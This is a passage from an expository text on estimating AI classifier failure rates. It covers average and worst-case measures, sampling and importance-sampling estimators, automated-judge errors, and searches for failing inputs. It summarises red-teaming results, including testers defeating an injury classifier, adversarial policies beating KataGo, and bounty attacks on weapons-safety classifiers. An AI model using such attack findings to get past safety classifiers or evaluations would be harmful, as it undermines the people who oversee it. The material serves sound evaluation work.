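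Dong and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent draws from the profile. The chance of at least one failure in $T$ uses is then exactly $1-(1-\lambda)^T$, where $\lambda$ is the average error. For the message filter, this chance is about 91% over 1,000 random messages. The formula has the same form as the worst-case bound, but it does not apply when a sender chooses the messages.

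Civil aviation also sets its targets as averages. Pai explains that a quantitative safety objective is an acceptable upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight, with stricter limits for more severe effects. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. In an earlier safety analysis, the limit for missed signs was $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Assuming two signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to get the target for the sign detector, which amounts to using the $T\varepsilon$ bound in reverse with $T = 2$.

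An average is the right measure when inputs arise without regard to the classifier's weaknesses and engineers can measure the operational profile and notice when it changes. Airport signs meet these conditions fairly well, since nobody is likely to repaint them to defeat a detector. An average can still be suitable when errors have severe consequences, because a regulator can require it to be very small. It suits the message filter poorly because senders change the traffic as they learn the filter's weaknesses.

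Dong and colleagues also prefer an average because, they argue, every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, and hardly any learned model will withstand every possible disturbance of every input. This is a serious objection to using the worst case for a deterministic classifier, whose worst-case error probability will nearly always be 1. The argument is weaker for a classifier that samples its answers, because a bound such as $10^{-6}$ permits some risk at every input.

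### One absurd input

Another objection to the supremum is that a single absurd input can determine it. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) notes that removing the worst example from a test set would probably change a worst-case measure of robustness. It adds that an average measure has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the examples were drawn. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, think people probably want something between the two. They think a worst-case measure can overestimate the risk from regions so small that a random disturbance would almost never land in them.

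Whether this objection succeeds depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a filter always misclassifies one particular message, which makes up one in every $10^{12}$ messages it receives. At a million messages a day, that message would arrive by chance about once in 2,700 years. If inputs arrive only by chance, a worst-case error probability of 1 therefore describes the operator's risk poorly. But a sender who discovers the message can send it deliberately and share it with others.

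The operator can exclude harmless gibberish from the domain. Inputs that matter but that nobody is likely to find are harder to handle. They get full weight in the supremum but almost none in an average.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Several measures give rare inputs more weight than the average does without depending solely on the worst input. The simplest is to average the error within each of several groups and report the highest result. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* proposes measures of this kind for image classifiers, because a model with good overall accuracy can do unexpectedly badly on particular classes. The result depends on how the inputs are grouped. If 1% of all messages were forbidden, including all the coded ones, coded messages would make up 1% of the forbidden class, and their error probability of 0.60 would add only 0.006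 to the error for that class.

A *quantile* avoids the need to choose groups. It is the supremum after ignoring the worst share $\rho$ of inputs, as Robey and colleagues do. With $\rho = 0.001$, the filter's quantile is 0.05. The survey on distributionally robust optimization points out that if a domain contains at least a share $1-\rho$ of the traffic, the supremum over that domain is at least as large as this quantile. An upper bound proved only for that domain therefore also bounds the quantile for all the traffic. The quantile gives no information about the ignored inputs, so it would still be 0.05 if the filter got every coded message wrong.

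*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes account of how bad those inputs are. It is the mean of $p(x)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of the traffic. For $\alpha = 0.001$, this worst part consists of all the coded messages, with a share of 0.0001, and enough multilingual messages to make up the other 0.0009:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.001} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.60 + 0.0009 \times 0.05}{0.001} = 0.105.$$

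A common shortcut is to average $p(x)$ over all inputs at or above the quantile. Here it gives 0.0555, because it includes every multilingual message. The shortcut works only if $p(x)$ has zero probability of exactly equaling the quantile, a condition that Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) state in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*.

Li and colleagues show that CVaR is also the highest average error in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. For a model that predicts doses of a blood thinner, they suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% in their data. An evaluator can also choose the highest acceptable error and solve for $\alpha$. If the message filter's operator accepts an average error of 5%, $\alpha$ is about 0.0114, so every group with at least 1.14% of the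 traffic has an acceptable average error, but smaller groups may not. The evaluator also has to choose which attributes can define a group. If language is the only one, coded messages are counted under whatever language they resemble, and their error rate is not measured separately.

CVaR can also be read as a version of the supremum in the equation at the start that limits which distributions are allowed. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it, for low rewards instead of high errors, as the mean under the worst distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. For the filter with $\alpha = 0.001$, the worst allowed distribution has 10% coded messages and 90% multilingual ones, which again gives 0.105. An operator who is confident that no kind of message will become more than 1,000 times as common can therefore use 0.105 as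 an upper bound on the average error. That confidence would be hard to justify for a new code, which may go from almost no use to heavy use in a week.

*$L^q$ norms* form a continuous scale between the average and the worst case:

$$\|p\|_q = \left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)^q]\right)^{1/q}.$$

When $q = 1$, the norm is the average error. As $q$ grows, the norm depends more on the largest values of $p(x)$, and in the limit it becomes their essential supremum. For large $q$, the filter's norm comes almost entirely from coded messages and is about $0.60 \times 0.0001^{1/q}$. The table compares the norm with the other measures, and the last column shows how each would change if the filter got every coded message wrong.

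| Measure | Filter as it is | Every coded message wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| $L^2$ norm | 0.0084 | 0.0116 |
| Quantile, $\rho = 0.001$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.0555 | 0.0595 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| $L^{10}$ norm | 0.239 | 0.398 |
| $L^{100}$ norm | 0.547 | 0.912 |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 1 |

$L^q$ norms are hard to interpret. No kind of message has an error probability of 0.239, and no obvious subpopulation has that average. Robey and colleagues similarly complain that there is no clear relationship between $q$ and how robust a classifier is. The norm does limit the share of bad inputs, since the share with $p(x) \geq t$ is at most $(\|p\|_q/t)^q$. The $L^2$ norm alone implies that at most 0.028% of messages have an error probability of 0.5 or more, while the true figure is 0.01%.

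Rice and colleagues apply these norms to random disturbances of an image. They take the norm of the loss, which penalizes wrong or unsure answers and can exceed 1, and average the result over test images. On CIFAR-10 at $q = 1$, an ordinary network had a lower loss than an adversarially trained one, 0.453 against 0.733. The order had reversed by $q = 10$, and at $q = 1000$ the estimates were 4.991 for the ordinary network and 0.796 for the adversarially trained one.

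When $q$ is large, the result also takes a lot of computation to estimate, because it depends on disturbances that random sampling seldom finds. For the ordinary network at $q = 1000$, plain sampling gave an estimate of only 1.216, while a method that begins with ordinary random disturbances and gradually favors those with a high loss gave 4.991. A direct search for the worst disturbance reached a still higher average loss of 18.142.

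*Probabilistic robustness* applies the quantile idea to the neighbourhood of each input. An input counts as robust if at most a share $\rho$ of random disturbances lead to a wrong label. Robey and colleagues designed a training method for this, called probabilistically robust learning, which minimizes CVaR because CVaR is never lower than the corresponding quantile and is easier to optimize.

In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, the accuracy lost by demanding this kind of robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any fixed $\rho$ above 0. The loss doesn't vanish when $\rho = 0$. This is because only one direction leads straight to the boundary between the classes. In many dimensions, a random disturbance hardly moves an input in that direction, but an attacker can put the whole disturbance into it.

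In their CIFAR-10 experiments with $\rho = 0.01$, 88.55% of test images were robust after the new training method, compared with 79.17% after ordinary training and 82.90% after the best adversarial training. But when an attack searched for a bad disturbance, the new method's accuracy fell to 0.71%, while the best adversarially trained network still classified 50.02% of images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues later concluded instead that adversarial training usually produces better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for the purpose. However, they score only the images that a network labels correctly before any disturbance, which favors networks with low ordinary accuracy. They report that, with $\rho = 0.01$, 98.01% of these images were robust after a standard form of adversarial training and 94.9% after training with uniform random noise. Multiplying by each network's ordinary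 accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that were both correctly labeled and robust. This share is 82% for adversarial training and 89% for random noise, so the order reverses. The share of all images is the relevant figure for someone who cares about wrong labels whatever their cause.

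## Measuring the error probability at one input

Every measure so far depends on $p(x)$, the probability that the system fails on one fixed input. The message filter's values came from an invented table, but for a real system someone has to estimate $p(x)$.

If the filter answers with a single token, an operator who can see the model's probability for each label can read off $p(x)$. But if the filter writes an explanation before its label, or if the system is a chatbot and any harmful answer counts as a failure, there are far too many failing texts to list. Testers then run the system repeatedly on the same input and estimate $p(x)$ as the fraction of runs that fail.

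### Repeated sampling

Suppose a tester runs the system $n$ times on the same input, with fresh random draws, and $k$ outputs violate the specification. The natural estimate of $p = p(x)$ is $k/n$, which is right on average and has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, explains for detectors that either respond or don't. When failures are rare, the ratio of the standard deviation to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. If $p = 10^{-4}$, the standard deviation after 10,000 runs is about as large as $p$, and reducing it to a tenth of $p$ takes about a million runs.

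The usual textbook interval extends about two standard deviations on either side of the estimate $k/n$, which also replaces the unknown $p$ in the formula for the standard deviation. Lu warns that this interval can be inappropriate even when $n$ is fairly large. When there are no failures, it shrinks to the single point 0, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval avoids this. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which $k$ or more would. Whatever the true $p$ is, at least 95% of intervals constructed in this way contain it. Software finds the ends from the beta distribution, using a formula given in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013):

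$$p_L = B(0.025;\, k,\, n-k+1), \qquad p_U = B(0.975;\, k+1,\, n-k),$$

where $B(u; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ falls with probability $u$. If $k = 0$, the lower end is 0. Here are some results a tester might get when $p$ is near $10^{-4}$:

| Runs | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
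| 10,000 | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 100,000 | 10 | $10^{-4}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $10^{-4}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The first row is not unusual. With $p = 10^{-4}$, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs.

A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. With no failures, the limit is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$. So 10,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and a limit of $10^{-6}$ takes three million runs without a failure. The system's true error probability also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing the test. If $p$ is $10^{-5}$, a tester who makes 30,000 runs to show that $p \leq 10^{-4}$ still has a 26% chance of seeing at least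 one failure.

These intervals apply to an input chosen before the runs. If a tester looks for the worst case by testing many inputs and picking the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose 1,000 messages all have $p = 0.01$ and the tester runs each 100 times. There is a 97% chance that the classifier gets at least one message wrong five or more times, which makes the highest estimate at least 0.05. Testing the chosen message again and using only the new runs removes this bias. For an upper limit that holds for all 1,000 messages at once, the tester can divide the 5% chance that the limit is too low equally among them, which raises $3/n$ to about $10/n$.

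### What repeated sampling reveals

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to chatbots. They define the *query-risk* of a request as the probability that an automated judge rates the model's answer as harmful. This is $p(x)$ with the judge's verdict as the specification.

They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. None of the requests used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). For each request, they compared one greedy answer, which a model gives with sampling off, with 10,000 sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

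| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is a share of requests, not an error probability, and it can include requests with a query-risk of only $10^{-4}$. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these requests. It could also have ranked the models wrongly, because Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of answers per request passed about 1,000.

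A few samples per prompt can be enough to estimate the average, though. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. With 5 samples per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and with 150 samples, 7.54% were. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

To make better use of the extra samples, they also trained a program to predict which of the prompts with no failures so far were most likely to fail later, using only the 5-sample results and features of the text. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25.4% of the failing prompts that further sampling revealed. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 18.7%. Choosing prompts at random would have found 10%.

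### Importance sampling

When $p(x)$ is small, plain sampling needs many runs to find a single failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid sampling by computing the probability of a specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. If that text counts as a failure, its probability is a lower bound on $p(x)$, but the bound may be far below $p(x)$ because the model may fail in many other ways.

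*Importance sampling* can estimate the whole of $p(x)$. It draws outputs from a different model, the *proposal*, which fails more often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. $P(y)$ is the probability that the target model gives output $y$ on the input, and $Q(y)$ is the probability that the proposal does.

1. Sample $n$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the proposal.
2. Set $h(y_i) = 1$ if output $y_i$ violates the specification and 0 if it doesn't.
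3. For each failing output, compute the likelihood ratio $P(y_i)/Q(y_i)$. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens.
4. Add up the ratios of the failing outputs and divide by $n$:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose $p(x) = 10^{-4}$, 20% of outputs sampled from the proposal fail, and every failing output is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target. Out of 500 samples, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is about $100 \times (1/2000) / 500 = 10^{-4}$. Its standard deviation is about 9% of $p(x)$. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million samples to be as precise.

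The estimate is unbiased because $Q$ cancels when we take its expected value:

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = p(x).$$

The proposal must be able to produce every failing output that the target can produce. If it can't, the sum leaves some failures out and the estimate is too low on average.

Being right on average is not enough, however, because the variance can be enormous. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general formula, which here becomes

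$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}\,h(y) - p(x)^2\right).$$

The sum is large if the proposal rarely produces a failing output that is fairly likely under the target. The ideal proposal produces only failing outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight then equals $p(x)$ and the variance is zero, but building such a proposal would require a way to sample the target's failures directly.

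Suppose the target fails in two ways, A and B, each with probability $0.5 \times 10^{-4}$. The proposal produces A 20% of the time but B only once in a million samples. A batch of 500 samples almost never includes B, so the estimate is usually about $0.5 \times 10^{-4}$, half the true value. In about one batch in 2,000, B appears with a weight of 50 and the estimate rises to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many batches, although hardly any single estimate is close to it.

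A tester who never sees B has no sign of trouble, since the standard error calculated from the sample is only about 9% of the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance is unreliable evidence that importance sampling has converged. They suggest checking instead that no single weight makes up a large share of the total. They admit that this check can also fail, and it would fail here because B, which has the large weight, isn't in the sample.

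They also show that the number of samples needed for a rare event is often about $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[P(y)/(p(x)\,Q(y))]$ over the target's failures. With far fewer samples, the result is usually an underestimate. The rule assumes that the logarithm stays close to its average, but in the example with A and B it varies a great deal, and $e^D$ is only about 1,100. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition without this assumption. The number of samples $n$ must become large compared with the ratio $P(y)/(p(x)\,Q(y))$ for nearly all of the target's failures. For B this ratio is 500,000, so the tester needs millions of samples.

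### How well it works on language models

Angell and colleagues used modified copies of each target model that give harmful answers more often, and blended each copy with the original to keep it close. A stronger modification produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the target's own, which raises the variance of the estimate. The researchers therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

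They report that importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. They found a similar reduction for two other kinds of failure, flattering the user and making up facts, on a small set of harmless questions.

The evidence for this saving is weaker at the smallest probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which contain only about one harmful answer if $p = 10^{-4}$. Agreement with such a value confirms little more than the order of magnitude. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. If $p = 10^{-5}$, plain sampling either finds none or gives an estimate of at least $10^{-4}$, ten times too high, so the remaining requests can't provide a fair check. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling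 estimated $p$ at $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. No feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm that, and the true value may well be higher, since importance sampling with too few samples usually gives an underestimate.

The method needs the model's weights, both to build the proposal and to compute the likelihood ratios. Outsiders testing a closed model generally have to rely on repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions and answers, with models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and to conversations, where each sample's weight is a product of one likelihood ratio per turn. Variance could become a serious problem in conversations. If each turn multiplied the number of samples needed by 3, a ten-turn conversation would need about 59,000 times as many samples as it would with a proposal that matched the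 target perfectly.

Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues found that a harmless rewording can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, so another language model usually decides which outputs fail. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and $b$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an acceptable output. The share of outputs that it flags is, on average,

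$$m = s\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, which would be a good judge, the results are:

| True error probability | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000% |
| 0.0001 | 1.009% |
| 0.001 | 1.089% |
| 0.01 | 1.890% |

An input with $p = 10^{-4}$ is almost indistinguishable from one that never fails. Even a tester who knew $b$ exactly would need about five million runs for the difference between the first two rows to reach two standard deviations. Real judges can be much worse. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the best available combination of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The responses were unusually hard to judge because they came from jailbreak attempts. The benchmark therefore grades systems relative to a fixed reference, and its documentation warns against treating absolute failure rates as precise.

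False alarms have an even larger effect on the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. A judge with $b = 10^{-4}$ would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. False alarms can't explain all of Angell and colleagues' table, because that rate on every request would have produced much more than 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. But the rate may be higher for models that word their refusals differently. Importance sampling doesn't correct for false alarms, since it estimates $m$ and not $p$. Comparing it with plain sampling doesn't reveal the problem either when both methods use the same judge.

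The most direct remedy is to have people check every flagged output. In a million runs with $p = 10^{-4}$, the judge in the table would flag about 10,089 outputs, of which 90 are real failures. Reading that many is tedious but possible. The result estimates $s\,p$, so the tester still has to allow for failures the judge missed.

Another remedy is to correct $m$ arithmetically. Solving the equation for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator,

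$$\hat{p} = \frac{m-b}{s-b}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates $s$ and $b$ from outputs that both people and the judge have labeled, and derives an interval that includes the uncertainty in both. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty from labeling comes from $b$, so most of the labels should go to acceptable outputs. The correction works well for common failures, but for $p = 10^{-4}$ and $b$ near 0.01, people would have to label millions of acceptable outputs to measure $b$ accurately enough.

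The labels also have to come from outputs on which $s$ and $b$ are the same as on the outputs being measured. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, their correction still works when the mix of outputs changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that $s$ and $b$ can differ greatly between models. For one judge marking biology answers, $s - b$ was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction for both models can reverse which one appears more accurate.

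Broadwater and Broadwater's data show a similar difference. Their judge agreed with a human on 80.0% of 200 responses, and the reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 16% of the responses the human considered safe. But it flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses in the main experiment, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower.

If the judge flags nothing, there are no false alarms, but it may still have missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported failure rate of 0% places no bound on the true rate without independent human data. The $3/n$ rule applies to $s\,p$, so the upper limit on $p$ is $3/(sn)$. With 10,000 runs and a sensitivity of $s = 0.2$, that limit is 0.0015 instead of 0.0003. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, $p$ could be anything up to 1.

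## Searching for the worst input

Repeated sampling measures the error probability at a chosen input. To learn about the worst case, a tester has to look for inputs where that probability is high. Each one gives a lower bound on the worst-case error probability. For example, if the message filter mislabels a coded message in 600 of 1,000 runs, its worst-case error probability is at least 0.57, with 95% confidence.

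A single confirmed mistake shows that a deterministic classifier's worst-case error probability is 1, so researchers who test such classifiers mostly report how hard it was to find a mistake, or how serious the mistakes were.

### Ways to search

Random sampling needs only a supply of inputs and a way to judge the outputs, but it is slow when failing inputs are rare. A tester who samples from the filter's traffic needs 10,000 draws on average to see one coded message.

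Other methods use earlier results to choose the next input. They work best with a numerical score, such as the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, because a score shows whether a change brought the input closer to being misclassified.

*Gradient-guided search* needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The search tries the most promising changes, keeps the best result and repeats. This works well on images, whose pixels can change gradually, but the gradient is only a rough guide for text. The search also gets stuck at any input that no small change makes worse. If the filter handles half-coded messages as well as plain ones, the search will probably never get from a plain message to a fully coded one.

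*Evolutionary search* needs only the scores. It randomly alters a collection of inputs and keeps the highest-scoring results. Some versions keep the best input of each kind so that the collection doesn't fill up with near-copies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such a search for situations in which game-playing agents fail. This search is faster than training an opponent because it needs neither gradients nor training.

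A search can also fit a statistical model to the results so far and test the inputs for which the model predicts a high or very uncertain score. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, compared search methods on programs that predict what will happen after an action. One simulated task had 12,016 possible starting conditions, of which each search could test 64. Random search found a condition with an error score above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of its runs, and the statistical model did so in 40.6%. A method that combined the model with small changes to the worst conditions found so far succeeded in 54.7%, although its lead over the model alone could be due to chance. No method was best on every task, and in four studies on Atari games, random search or the statistical model alone did better than the combined method.

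A language model can also write the test inputs. Developers can train it by rewarding successful attacks, which takes a lot of computation and a reliable judge. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, reports that the attackers often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies, and that their attacks didn't always work on other defenders.

People are slow and expensive, but they know things about the world that an automated search may not use. For example, someone who has seen teenagers hide messages from their parents might try a home-made code within minutes.

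### Why the highest estimate is too high

The upward bias from reporting the highest of many estimates grows with the number of inputs. Suppose 10,000 inputs all have an error probability of 0.01 and the tester runs each of them 100 times. A typical input fails once. The probability that a given input fails six or more times is only about 0.0005, but about five of the inputs will do so by luck. There is a 92% chance that the highest observed failure rate is 6% or 7%, even though every input has a true rate of 1%. A confidence interval doesn't correct this bias if it ignores how the tester chose the input. For 7 failures in 100 runs, the exact 95% interval is 2.9% to 13.9%, which excludes the true value.

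As before, the remedy is to test the chosen input again and count only the new runs. In this example, 1,000 new runs would produce about 10 failures.

Noise can also hide a bad input. Suppose one of the 10,000 inputs has an error probability of 0.05. It has a 56% chance of failing at least five times in its 100 runs, but about 34 of the ordinary inputs will do the same. Running all 35 another 1,000 times separates them, because the bad input will fail about 50 times and the others about 10 times each. This adds 35,000 runs to the million the tester has already made. Reporting the highest of the 35 error rates still leaves some bias, which the tester can remove by re-estimating that input's error rate from a new set of runs.

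After each search ended, Shi and colleagues re-tested the conditions it had selected, using new random seeds. The average error was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting condition, so the selected conditions were indeed worse, but only by about 11%. Shi and colleagues recommend that failure reports include the input, the search budget, the error measure, the re-test result and the behavior of similar inputs.

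A search for the input with the highest rate of flagged answers will favor inputs that trigger false alarms from an automated judge. Fresh runs don't correct these errors, so people still have to check the flagged answers.

### Searching for missed injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to find a text classifier's failures and train it to avoid them (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The classifier read three sentences from a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. To make the classifier very cautious, the researchers had it reject any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, on a scale where 100% means certain injury. As a result, it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

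People labeled 2,447 of the 100,033 ordinary test examples as injurious, and the classifier missed two of them. After adversarial training, in which the researchers added failures found by testers to the training data, it again missed two. With so few misses, the 95% interval for the share of injuries missed runs from 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could have failed to detect even a large improvement.

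The researchers also measured the average time paid testers needed to write an example that got past the classifier. Some testers had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

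Random testing found about one missed injury per 50,000 examples, and at least two people had to label each example. A tester with the tool, by contrast, could produce a missed injury in under half an hour. Adversarial training doubled the time, but a determined person could still make the classifier fail within a morning.

Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, the first author, published a more critical account under the username dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, but they wrote that the classifier was not robust and that "the tone of our original blog post was too positive". After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough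 to let it through.

The paid testers had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to an injury the day before, so the classifier had not trained on anything so blatant. Many testers had also found a simple tactic and reused it. dmz suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of these examples, with little benefit elsewhere. If so, the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes applies to one style of attack. The team thought better choices, such as retraining more often, might have given a better result, so the post doesn't conclude that adversarial training can't work.

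### Beating superhuman Go programs

The injury classifier was a small model. Go programs play far better than any human, so they are a good test of whether such weaknesses disappear in much more capable systems.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour.

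In classifier terms, the opponent's strategy is the input and a loss by KataGo is a failure. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo usually detects too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

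KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a 2023 version that used little search. But after the opponent was trained further against the new versions, it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched much more.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, each against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

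| Defense | Positions searched per move | Games lost to the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the opponents in the first two rows took about 6% and less than 5% of the computation used to train the programs they beat. The defenses made attacks require more computation. When the program trained in nine rounds searched 4,096 positions per move, the opponent in the table won only 4% of games. Another opponent, trained with 26% of the program's training computation, won 42% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

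Opponents trained against several intermediate programs from the nine rounds won few games, which made those programs look hard to beat. The final opponent beat all of these programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training, so the programs had never been especially robust.

KataGo is a counterexample to the claim that very high average performance guarantees a good worst case, although, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

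### Recent results on classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how the success of a search grows with the computation spent on it in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at a conference in 2025). They trained language models of many sizes as classifiers, for example to detect spam, and used automated searches to find short strings that changed a correct label when added to a text. The spam classifiers were at least 98% accurate on unaltered messages. For one family of models, a search that used a millionth as much computation as the model's initial training changed about half of the correct labels. After a small amount of adversarial training, a search using the same amount of computation changed fewer than 10%.

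In both cases, attacks that used more computation succeeded steadily more often. For every model size Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so the defender might eventually have the advantage with very large models. They warn that a classifier that resists today's best attacks may not resist the same attacks run for longer.

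The largest recent tests with human searchers were of the classifiers that the AI company Anthropic uses to stop its chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) replayed a sample of testers' attack prompts against several set-ups. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when a classifier also checked the prompt, and 0.5% when another checked the answer as well. According to the paper, the results for an improved version of the classifiers may not be representative, because the testers had not been attacking that version.

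Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by having testers attack each version directly. They offered rewards for strategies that worked across eight dangerous test questions, and counted a strategy as a serious failure of the defense if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
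|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one serious failure took 30 hours to find. This version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so the result didn't come from blocking everything.

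The production version is probably harder to break than the oldest one, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the two were equally hard to break, and every attempt had the same chance of success, there would be about a 15% chance that the production version had at most one of their 14 combined failures. Real attempts build on one another, which increases the uncertainty.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

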